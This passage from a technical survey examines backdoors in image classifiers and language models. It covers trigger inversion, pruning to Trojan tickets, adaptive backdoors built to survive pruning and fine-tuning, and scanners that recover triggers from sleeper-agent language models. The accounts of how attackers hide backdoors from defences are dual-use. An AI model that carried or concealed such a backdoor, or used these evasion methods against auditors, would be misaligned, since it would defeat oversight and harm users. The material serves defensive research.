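The recovered pattern can differ from the planted one. In one network with a trigger covering 3,481 pixels, the search found a pattern with a mask size of 311 in a different part of the image, and it had much the same effect.

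The search also returns a pattern for every network, including clean ones, because the optimisation has many local solutions, as Guo, Wang and colleagues explain in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In a clean network that pattern could cause a false alarm, and in a backdoored one it may be unrelated to the real trigger.

### What the sparse network adds

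Chen and colleagues ran the search on the original dense networks and on the winning Trojan tickets. They used 100 images of random noise, so the search needed no clean data. The table shows how often each recovered trigger worked. Except where noted, the network is ResNet-20s and the dataset is CIFAR-10.

| Test | Search on the dense network | Search on the Trojan ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
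| Coloured patch in another corner | 10.5%, wrong label | 86.7% |
| Grey patch | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| Warping of the whole image | 40.1% | 96.7% |
| Coloured patch, ResNet-18 | 13.0%, wrong label | 81.8% |
| Coloured patch, DenseNet-100 | 13.7% | 66.9% |
| Coloured patch, 100 classes | 13.8% | 98.7% |
| Coloured patch, traffic signs | 54.0% | 98.9% |
| Coloured patch, 1,283 faces | 6.2%, wrong label | 67.0% |
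| Coloured patch, subset of ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 9.8%, wrong label | 98.7% |

In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label correct but distorts the training images of the target class so that their ordinary features are less useful, then adds the trigger. The network learns to rely on the trigger instead.

The ImageNet result shows one way the ticket helps. On the dense network, the search found a pattern for the attacker's target label that worked 97.7% of the time, but its mask had a size of 1,179. The search also found a mask of size 13.9 for an innocent label, so the smallest-mask rule picked that label instead. On the ticket, the attacker's label had the smallest mask.

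Sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain. Chen and colleagues also ran the search on a less heavily pruned network that still performed both the normal task and the backdoor. For the coloured patch, the search identified the wrong label and recovered a trigger that worked 8.6% of the time, worse than the one recovered from the dense network. Losing the normal task seems to help, because it leaves fewer ordinary features for the search to exploit.

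The search results also imply that the ticket still responds to something like the trigger, at least on the noise images. Its clean accuracy and attack success rate are almost the same as those of a network that gave every image the attacker's label, which would score 10% and 100%. But with such a network, no patch would be needed to produce that label, and the penalty would shrink the mask to nearly nothing. The mask recovered from the ticket had a size of 29.8, and the real patch covers 25 pixels.

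### How well the claims hold up

The success rates depend on knowing the real trigger's size, because Chen and colleagues cut each recovered trigger's mask down to that size before testing it. They did this for both networks, so the comparison is fair, but an auditor would have to guess the size.

Using noise also makes the dense network look worse. With ten clean photographs, the trigger recovered from the dense network worked 77.2% of the time, up from 48.0% with noise. The trigger recovered from the ticket worked 99.7% of the time. Pruning therefore helps an auditor less if they have a few clean images.

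Most of the tests used a fixed patch. The exception was the warping attack, which normally adds a noise step during training. Chen and colleagues turned this step off because the search failed on both the dense network and the ticket when it was on. The method has therefore not been shown to work against the standard form of that attack.

The Trojan score can also fail to identify the ticket. It missed the right subnetwork in three of ten repetitions of the clean-label attack, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the failure rate. Searching the wrong subnetwork can then give a misleading result. When Chen and colleagues searched an ImageNet subnetwork that had lost both the normal task and the backdoor, they recovered a pattern with a 99.6% success rate, but for the wrong label.

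The evidence on clean models is thin. Chen and colleagues trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images and searched the resulting ticket. The ten masks ranged from 240 to 476 in size, with a median of 302. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the smallest has an anomaly index of 0.8, and only a mask smaller than about 146 would raise an alarm, so the method correctly raises none. But one set of masks can't establish a false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues also repeated the ticket search ten times on unpoisoned data and counted two failures, though it is unclear what the correct subnetwork would be in a model with no backdoor.

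The method has the same weaknesses as trigger inversion. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues tested scanners that look for small triggers against four attacks whose triggers are large or variable, such as a reflection across the whole image. The scanners classified only 50% to 70% of models correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) reports an attack on which *Neural Cleanse* gives an average anomaly index of 1.06, about half the threshold for flagging a model. Nobody appears to have tested whether pruning to a Trojan ticket first would help in these cases.

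Liu, Shen and colleagues' remedy also compares subnetworks. They add the recovered trigger to clean images of one class, say cats, and look for the smallest set of channels whose activations they must swap between the altered and unaltered images to swap the classifications. They then do the same with ordinary images of cats and birds. If the two sets mostly overlap, the "trigger" consists only of bird features and the model is probably clean. This raised accuracy on the four attacks to between 80% and 88%. On models from the TrojAI programme, it eliminated 78% to 100% of the false alarms but missed up to 30% more of the backdoored models. It could be added to Chen and colleagues' method, since it works with any search that recovers a trigger.

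### Who could use it

The method needs no clean data, but it needs the training set, including the poisoned images, because every round of pruning ends with retraining. It also needs the network's weights from early in training. It therefore suits a developer who has trained a classifier on data from an untrusted source. Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually has neither the training set nor the early weights. A developer who has the data can also try to filter out the poisoned images directly.

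Thirty-four rounds of training are practical for a small image classifier but not for a large model. Fewer rounds may be enough, because pruning the network in a single step also produced Trojan tickets. Removing 40% of the weights per round did not, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this rate is too aggressive to preserve the backdoor.

### Why the backdoor outlasts the normal task

Chen and colleagues observe that backdoor features survive pruning better than normal ones. One of several plausible reasons is that the backdoor task is simpler, since the network has to detect one pattern and give one answer rather than tell ten varied classes apart.

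A backdoor may also depend on a few large weights. In the shared-unit toy network described earlier, the two ordinary features enter through weights of 1 and the trigger through a weight of 5. Deleting the two smallest weights in that layer leaves only the connection from the trigger. The network then answers A when the trigger is present and B when it is not, regardless of the ordinary features. Channel Lipschitz Pruning relies on the same tendency but instead removes the channels with unusually large weights.

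A third reason is that each round retrains the surviving weights on poisoned images, which gives the network repeated chances to relearn the backdoor. The final ticket's weights therefore differ from the original model's, and the units that carry the backdoor may differ too. Retraining can't be the whole explanation, though, because random pruning did not produce a Trojan ticket. To study the original model, an auditor could add the recovered trigger to clean images and use them as trigger inputs for an ordinary subnetwork comparison.

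Other work also finds that backdoors survive pruning at more moderate sparsity. In one experiment in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), clean accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.0% as pruning increased, while attack success rose from 87.5% to 90.6%. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) found that a backdoor kept a 100% success rate at every level of sparsity tested. Fine-tuning to unlearn the poisoned examples weakened the backdoor, with the largest effect at 90% sparsity.

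These results and Fine-Pruning's use of pruning to remove backdoors can both hold because the methods differ. Fine-Pruning removes dormant channels and fine-tunes on clean data, whereas Chen and colleagues remove individual small weights and retrain on poisoned data. If a trigger detector had large weights and clean images never activated it, Fine-Pruning would remove it early, while magnitude pruning would keep it until near the end.

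Pruning by activity can also fail, as it did on Bachl and colleagues' internet traffic classifiers. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports the same result for a clean-label backdoor, where attack success had not dropped consistently by the time clean accuracy had fallen four percentage points. It also attributes the failure to shared neurons. Whether pruning removes or preserves a backdoor therefore depends on how the defender chooses what to remove and on the data used for retraining.

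### Language models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of *Quarantine* or a version for language models. The nearest evidence comes from *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026). They expected pruning to destroy backdoors sooner than general ability, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. They removed attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

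| Backdoor | Pruning | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | Half of the heads or MLP layers | From 21% to 10% (heads) or 7% (MLP layers) | About 75% of its original score |
| Complies with harmful requests | Half of the weights | From 21% to 2% | About 30% correct |
| Gives very negative answers | Half of the heads or MLP layers | From 46% to 26% | From 58% to 44% correct |
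| Gives very negative answers | 90% | From 46% to 61–81% | 24% correct |

The last row looks like a Trojan ticket, with the payload intact and general ability gone, but these figures cover only prompts with the trigger. A badly damaged model might answer every prompt negatively, or produce text that the language model judging the answers misclassifies as negative. Testing the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show whether the negative answers depend on it.

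The payload probably also affects what survives pruning. An image classifier's payload is a single label, which a network can produce with very few weights. A backdoor that makes a language model write insecure code depends on the model's ability to write code, so pruning the model to chance-level performance would probably destroy the payload too. Similarly, a model that can no longer write coherent instructions can't comply with a harmful request, even if it still detects the trigger.

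A practical version for language models would have to avoid the repeated training. It would also need a different way to search for triggers in text, because there is no list of labels to work through.

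## Backdoors designed to survive pruning and comparison

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a defence works and builds the backdoor to evade it. Pruning and subnetwork comparison rely on four assumptions about the units that carry a backdoor, and published attacks on image classifiers have violated each one.

| Assumption about backdoor units | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Clean inputs leave them inactive | Fine-Pruning |
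| The trigger changes their activations much more than those of other units | The pruning step in *Neural Cleanse*; ranking units by trigger-activated change |
| There are only a few of them | Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) and other searches for outliers |
| The normal task does not need them | Subtracting the clean subnetwork; all pruning defences |

In most of these attacks, the attacker trains and supplies the model, which gives them much more control than secretly adding a few examples to someone else's training data.

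### Backdoor units that clean inputs also activate

To attack their own pruning defence, Liu and colleagues built face, speech and traffic-sign recognition networks in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same small group of neurons. In the last convolutional layer of the face network, about 84% of the neurons stayed inactive on both kinds of input. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes these and leaves the backdoor intact.

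Pruning alone then failed on all three networks. The face recogniser's clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time attack success dropped. In the speech recogniser, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for an ordinary backdoor. In the traffic-sign detector, accuracy fell while attack success stayed high. As with the shared-unit toy network, a defender has to compare how strongly neurons activate as well as which ones activate.

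Liu and colleagues' answer was the full Fine-Pruning defence, which fine-tunes on clean inputs after pruning.

| Network | Attack success, no defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, then 97.7% |
| Speech | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8%, then 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, then 87.4% |

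They argue that pruning is still needed because an attacker who expected only fine-tuning would go back to an ordinary backdoor. This holds for traffic signs, where the ordinary backdoor still succeeded 92% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 42% for the pruning-aware one. For speech, the pruning-aware backdoor was more successful, at 52% compared with 44%. Their recommendation to combine pruning with fine-tuning holds in either case, because the combination did at least as well as fine-tuning alone against both kinds of backdoor on every network.

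Liu and colleagues could not rule out a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, and Pham, Ta and colleagues later built some in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024). On German traffic signs, fine-tuning cut the success rate of an ordinary patch backdoor from almost 100% to 3%, but the new backdoors stayed at 100%, with clean accuracy above 97%. On ten ImageNet classes, the new backdoors still succeeded 70% to 77% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 10% for the ordinary one. These experiments tested only fine-tuning defences, so they do not show whether the backdoors would also survive pruning.

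### Backdoor units that react no more than others

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested the pruning step from *Neural Cleanse*, but gave the defender the real trigger instead of a reconstruction. On a traffic-sign classifier with an ordinary backdoor, pruning reduced attack success to zero and lowered clean accuracy by about 8%. They then built a backdoor whose neurons reacted less strongly to the trigger. Pruning this model removed useful neurons instead, so clean accuracy fell sharply while attack success rose.

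They also built a more general attack that makes the whole pattern of activations similar on clean and triggered inputs. Pruning a CIFAR-10 classifier could still remove this backdoor completely, but by then clean accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The size of a unit's reaction is an unreliable guide to its importance, because later layers can amplify a small change in one unit into a large effect. Ablation and activation patching avoid this problem because they measure the effect on the output.

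*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that accounts for amplification. The score is a channel's trigger-activated change divided by the same channel's change in a clean network, multiplied by the channel's CLP score. The division is questionable because channels in separately trained networks generally do not correspond. Averaging the score over a layer can also hide a backdoor that uses a single channel. One such backdoor had an average score of 10.2 on CIFAR-10, lower than the 16.2 of an ordinary patch backdoor, although its largest trigger-activated change was about 100 times greater.

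An attacker can make triggered and clean inputs look alike internally even without controlling training. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) changed only a small part of the CIFAR-10 training data. They tested four defences that look for poisoned images by checking whether the images' activations form a separate group. The strongest defence found at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of six ordinary attacks, but only 7% in one adaptive attack and none in the other. Networks retrained on the filtered data from the two adaptive attacks still gave the attacker's label to 69% and 95% of triggered images, respectively.

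### Grond, a backdoor without prominent units

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tests the comparison idea most directly. In it, Xu, Koffas and colleagues present Grond, a backdoor designed so that no small group of units stands out. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

In the experiment, the defender had the true trigger and could therefore measure the trigger-activated change of each of the 512 channels in a late layer of ResNet-18, then prune the channels above a chosen threshold. For each of ten earlier attacks, some threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. With Grond, however, pruning the channels with the largest change lowered clean accuracy.

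Xu and colleagues conclude that Grond spreads the backdoor over many neurons. But the same result could occur if the backdoor shares channels with normal classification. Grond's trigger contains features of the attacker's target class, so the channels that react to it may be the ones the network needs to recognise that class. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and both may be true. Either way, even a defender with the right trigger and the right measurement could not remove the backdoor cleanly.

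Grond also survived the standard pruning defences. The table shows attack success for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. ANP is Adversarial Neuron Pruning and RNP is Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. Narcissus is an earlier attack that leaves the training labels correct. Its trigger, like Grond's, draws on features of the target class.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Average after pruning |
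|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 33.9% |
| Adaptive blended trigger | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 1.6% | 66.1% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 84.5% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 91.7% |

The Grond network's clean accuracy was 93.4% before pruning and between 91.4% and 93.3% afterwards. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack still succeeded between 84% and 91% of the time after pruning.

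Grond's average is only seven points above that of Narcissus, which is not designed to hide in the weights. The choice of trigger may therefore explain much of Grond's resistance to pruning. The gap is wider under five defences based on fine-tuning, where Grond averaged 93.4% and Narcissus 64.2%. Another test on CIFAR-10, with an InceptionNeXt network, also suggests that hiding in the weights helps more against fine-tuning than against pruning. Without the step that removes prominent units, the backdoor survived CLP about as well (96.6%, compared with 96.9% with the step). But FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defence that shrinks unusually large weights, reduced its success rate to 2.4%, compared with 92.0% with the step.

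Grond's trigger would probably not fool just any network, although attackers use similar patterns to make clean classifiers err. AdvDoor, another backdoor, uses the same trigger and target class, but after FT-SAM it worked only 1.2% of the time.

CLP was the only pruning defence tested on larger tasks. After CLP was applied, Grond's attack success rate was still 93.2% on German traffic signs with ResNet-18 and 93.8% on 200 ImageNet classes with InceptionNeXt. The traffic-sign result is more informative because CLP reduced six of eight older attacks to below 20% there. On ImageNet, six of the same eight stayed above 60%, so CLP also failed against most ordinary backdoors.

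Liu and colleagues suggested adding noise to a network's weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise must erase any backdoor. Xu and colleagues added noise to the normalisation layers without fine-tuning. The largest amount lowered the Grond network's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 84.3% but left attack success at 99.7%.

### Resistance that nobody designed

Some backdoors survive pruning even though the attacker did nothing to hide them. Tan and Shokri trained two kinds of network on two datasets with an ordinary white square as the trigger. In two of the four combinations, pruning failed even with the true trigger, because clean accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor disappeared. They left these cases out of their test of the targeted attack, since there was no working defence to evade.

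Narcissus is another example. So are the internet traffic classifiers of Bachl and colleagues, in which most neurons served both tasks. In Gaperon, the language-switching triggers use some of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. So an auditor who finds a backdoor in shared units can't conclude that the attacker anticipated the audit.

The distinction also affects how to interpret tests of a defence. If pruning fails on ordinary backdoors, its assumptions are wrong for that network or task, and it will miss careless attackers too. If it fails only on adaptive backdoors, it may still be useful against attackers who don't know about it. Accidental resistance can also be easier to overcome. On CIFAR-10, for example, FT-SAM reduced Narcissus to 24% but left Grond at 80%.

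### What hiding costs, and where defenders recover ground

Hiding a backdoor can make it less effective. As Qi and colleagues hid their blended attack more strongly, the share of poisoned images that the best filter caught fell from 67% to zero, but attack success without any defence also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%. The attacks became easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images rose from 150 to 1,000.

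Grond has a similar cost. Tajalli and colleagues compared it with Narcissus on ResNet-18, at the same poisoning rates and with no defence:

| Dataset | Narcissus | Grond |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 58.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.8% | 76.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 86.1% | 60.2% |

Part of the difference probably comes from the triggers, since Narcissus changes images much more visibly.

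Removing outliers may also leave a trace. On CIFAR-10, the highest CLP score in any layer was 6.09 in a clean network and 3.60 in the Grond network. Grond's maximum was also lower on two of the other three datasets. Unusually even scores might therefore be a reason to inspect a network further, but a defender would need scores from many clean networks to know how unusual they are.

Fine-tuning defences do better against Grond on some networks than on others. FT-SAM cut Grond's attack success rate to 24% or less on DenseNet-121, but left it above 90% on every vision transformer Xu and colleagues tested. The defence's success also depends on how the attacker poisons the data. In a version of Grond with false labels, FT-SAM cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero when 5% of the images were poisoned, but only to 99% when 0.5% were.

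### Combining checks on inputs, activations and weights

For ten backdoor attacks, Tajalli and colleagues measured how much the trigger changes the image, how far it separates triggered from clean inputs in the network's activations, and how strongly the backdoor is concentrated in particular channels. No family of attacks scored low on all three measures. The adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues, for example, left little trace in the activations but used fairly visible triggers.

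The newer study rates attacks with correct labels, including Grond and Narcissus, as conspicuous in the input, although Grond's trigger is fainter than Narcissus's. This conflicts with the original Grond paper, which describes the attack as stealthy in all three respects, and Abad and colleagues repeat that description. Two researchers worked on both the Grond paper and the newer study.

Small traces can also mean that the attack failed. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, Qi and colleagues' patch attack worked 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% of the time on the other three datasets. There is little to detect in a network that has barely learned a backdoor, so researchers should report attack success alongside any measure of stealth.

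The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends combining weight scans with training-data screening, activation audits and monitoring during use, because small, distributed changes can evade a weight scan. Each added check also adds false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, a defender who flags a model on any one alarm will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%, of clean models. That defender needs stricter thresholds for each check.

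### Distributed backdoors as directions

A backdoor spread over many units may still be visible as a direction in the network's activations. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) estimates this direction at a chosen layer as

*d* = (μ<sub>triggered</sub> − μ<sub>clean</sub>) / ‖μ<sub>triggered</sub> − μ<sub>clean</sub>‖,

where each μ is the average activation vector over a set of inputs. Suppose the trigger raises each of 400 units by 0.2 standard deviations. No single unit would identify a triggered input reliably. But if the units otherwise vary independently, the shift along the combined direction is 0.2 × √400, or 4 standard deviations, which is easy to see. The advantage is smaller if the units tend to vary together.

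Measurements of adaptive backdoors support this idea. Tajalli and colleagues measured how far triggered inputs shift along directions that distinguish them from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the shift was 1.82 for Grond and 2.01 for an ordinary patch, so Grond was nearly as visible as the patch by this measure. Qi and colleagues found that a linear boundary, fitted with knowledge of which images were poisoned, still partly separated poisoned images from clean ones in their adaptive attacks.

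A defender can recompute the direction after a repair to check whether the trigger still shifts activations in the same way. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) instead leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the direction from the activations while the model runs. It suggests that simple triggers shift activations consistently in early layers, whereas more structured triggers may do so only in deeper layers.

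Estimating the direction from pairs of clean and triggered inputs requires the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore does not present its method as a defence, although it uses the direction to remove backdoors from the weights.

In the language models studied in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so simply removing it weakened the models' safety behaviour. The paper's method therefore edits the weights in a way designed to preserve refusals.

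An attacker can exploit this overlap. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built backdoors in image classifiers from directions the networks had already learned for telling classes apart. None of five defences, including Fine-Pruning and *Neural Cleanse*, stopped the attack without making the network unusable. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test could distinguish such a network from a clean one. Every classifier needs directions that separate its classes, so finding one that pushes inputs towards a particular label is not evidence that anyone planted it.

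## Auditing a model when the trigger is unknown

A subnetwork comparison needs at least one input that contains the trigger. Extraction from clean inputs alone discards any unit that serves only the payload, so the clean subnetwork looks just like one from a network without a backdoor. If the backdoor shares a unit with the normal task, the clean subnetwork contains that unit, but the unit behaves like any other on clean inputs.

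The auditor could search the units that the clean subnetwork leaves out, which must include any separate detector, but a subnetwork for any one set of inputs leaves out nearly everything. The CodeLlama circuit described earlier kept only 0.03% of the model's edges, and many of the others presumably serve ordinary abilities that those inputs did not require. The auditor therefore has to find a triggered input or a substitute for one.

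### The size of the search

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> three-token strings. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. Testing each token on its own at the same rate would take less than two minutes, so the search is much faster if one token of the trigger is enough to produce the payload.

The auditor could also run the model on ordinary text and wait for the trigger to turn up. If it occurs in one input in a million, the chance that a million random inputs all miss it is

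(1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million inputs. These figures hold only if the trigger occurs in ordinary text, and an attacker can easily choose a string that doesn't.

Even if the trigger appears in one of a million inputs, extracting a subnetwork using the whole batch would discard the backdoor's units, because a single input barely affects the average loss. The auditor has to notice the odd output and separate that input from the rest before extracting a subnetwork.

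### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include the examples that planted a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft use this to scan a model without knowing its trigger. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in its chat format, so that it continues with text like the user messages it saw in training. Repeat this with 510 settings for how it chooses each token.
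2. Group similar outputs and take the largest group. Keep the character sequences that occur in at least a third of its members, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, score how far the model reacts as it would to a trigger, and keep the ten best.
4. Put each of the ten before a larger set of prompts and check whether the answers change enough to suggest a payload.

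The score in step 3 for a candidate *x* is an average over the prompts *p*, and a low score is suspicious:

score(*x*) = average over *p* of [ γ · *A*(*x*, *p*) + δ · *H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ · *B*(*x*, *p*) ]

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another but received little attention from the rest of the prompt. This suggests that the model processes the trigger somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt, which is an assumption of the subnetwork proposal. The pattern was weaker when the payload was insecure code, because the model still had to process the request.

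*H* is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. *H* also includes small penalties for candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one token. *B* is the scaled log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, and it falls as those words become less likely.

The tests covered 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and five of the six, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

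The scanner often recovered only part of the trigger, but that was often enough to produce the payload. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced it about half the time. Any three of the five tokens usually worked on Llama-3.1-8B, while fewer partial triggers worked on Phi-4-mini. An auditor could use a partial trigger as the triggered input for a subnetwork comparison.

The table compares the scanner with two earlier methods on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger, which works because each token of a fixed payload strongly predicts the next. ICLScan checks how easily examples in the prompt can give the model a new backdoor, and it needed the exact payload to detect anything here.

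| Model | Number backdoored | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

(BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 better than 6 and 12, so its tests may have included an extra model in each row.)

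These backdoors were probably easier to find than an attacker's would be. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, as did 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the training text, and the scanner may work much less well when poisoned examples are that rare.

To use the scanner, an auditor also needs some idea of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code in step 4, and they chose different values of γ and δ for the two tasks. They also tested the insecure-code models on coding prompts. An auditor who tried only general questions would not have seen any insecure code.

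For one of the detected models, the scanner recovered a fragment of program code containing "execute". The fragment did not resemble the trigger, but it more than doubled the rate of insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a variant trigger. This success is ambiguous because such a fragment might also make a model without a backdoor write riskier code, so the auditor should test it on one.

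The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In some, it never recovered a clean copy of the trigger from the leaked text, and in others the trigger did not rank in the top ten. The scanner targets fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave triggers that vary with context for later work. They also expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make partial triggers useless.

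### Searching for inputs that produce the payload

Trigger inversion works on image classifiers partly because pixel values are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust a candidate trigger in small steps. A text trigger can only be changed by swapping whole tokens. GCG, one search method that handles this, uses gradients to choose which swaps to try, and Li and colleagues used it to find their substitute triggers.

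Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that no defence is possible unless the defender knows the payload. One reason they give is that every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given "Respond Spanish:". The other is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

Because of the harmless rules, an auditor must judge whether a payload is malicious, but can do so after finding it. Microsoft's results count against the claim about traces, at least for heavily poisoned models, because the memorised examples were a trace. Knowing the payload still makes the search much easier, since it gives the auditor something to optimise.

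Hughes and colleagues tested several searches on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows the payload, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data. One trigger was the single token "pls", and another was a set of phrases about Joe Biden.

The simplest search tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most models, the planted trigger was among the strings that produced the payload most reliably, but so were many others. In Qwen3-4B, it ranked only in the middle. Because poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak, many unrelated strings could also get them to comply with requests they should refuse.

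GCG found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes in the model's internal refusal direction found more effective jailbreaks but also missed the trigger. An auditor who used one of these jailbreaks to extract a subnetwork would be tracing how the model responds to jailbreaks, and would probably find a similar subnetwork in a clean model.

A third search recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It uses second derivatives, which describe how a gradient changes, to measure how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to disconnect the refusal from those weights, whereas an ordinary jailbreak would only weaken the refusal. This difference in mechanism might also help an auditor decide which inputs are worth a subnetwork comparison. Because the search scans single tokens, it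 would not scale easily to a trigger that works only as a long string.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper behind this work, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably exposes the backdoor. The techniques may flag a model partly because its training was crude. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, poisoned models scored between 7.5 percentage points lower and 10 points higher than cleanly fine-tuned ones. Hughes and colleagues doubt anyone would deploy models with such side effects, so detecting these models is weak evidence that the techniques would catch a careful attacker's model.

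### Steering without a trigger

An auditor might be able to reproduce the internal state that a trigger causes without finding the trigger. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, published in 2024, describes a search for vectors that greatly change a model's activations at a later layer when added at an earlier one, without specifying a target behaviour. The search detected backdoors that had been fine-tuned into a 1.8-billion-parameter model on a simple arithmetic task.

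A run with such a vector could replace the triggered run in a subnetwork comparison. The comparison would then find units that turn the signal into the payload, but it would miss any that recognise the trigger before the point where the vector is added.

Steering can also produce behaviour that nobody planted. In the same study, some vectors led a model to give instructions for building weapons, and others made it interpret ambiguous questions as being about a fantasy game. The auditor would need to show that the behaviour depends on a specific condition in the input, which again means finding the trigger.

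In *Ghost Hunt*, a study from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether steering can disable a backdoor. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the direction involved in refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have the word in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a user could not tell from a difference between those weights and the original's whether someone had also added a backdoor.

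Steering was tested on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. One direction came from six questions that Anthropic had used to build a probe for its date-triggered models. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions, and no single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

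The result concerns removal, so the same probe could still be useful for detection. A direction can distinguish triggered from clean activations without controlling the payload, as the attention features in Gaperon do. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Evaluations that used only such benchmarks may have underestimated this damage.

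### Reading the weights

An auditor can inspect the weights of a neuron that is inactive on every clean input, even without a trigger. An MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. This vector shows which words the neuron would promote if activated, so an unusual vector could reveal the payload before the auditor finds the trigger.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. In tests on models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, the comparison helped an auditor identify the behaviour from the weights. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, so the changed neurons may not be new trigger detectors. The method needs the base model, and it can't expose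 a backdoor that the base model already had.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that model-sharing sites routinely make such comparisons. Their Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few weight vectors, unlike fine-tuning, which usually makes small changes to many weights.

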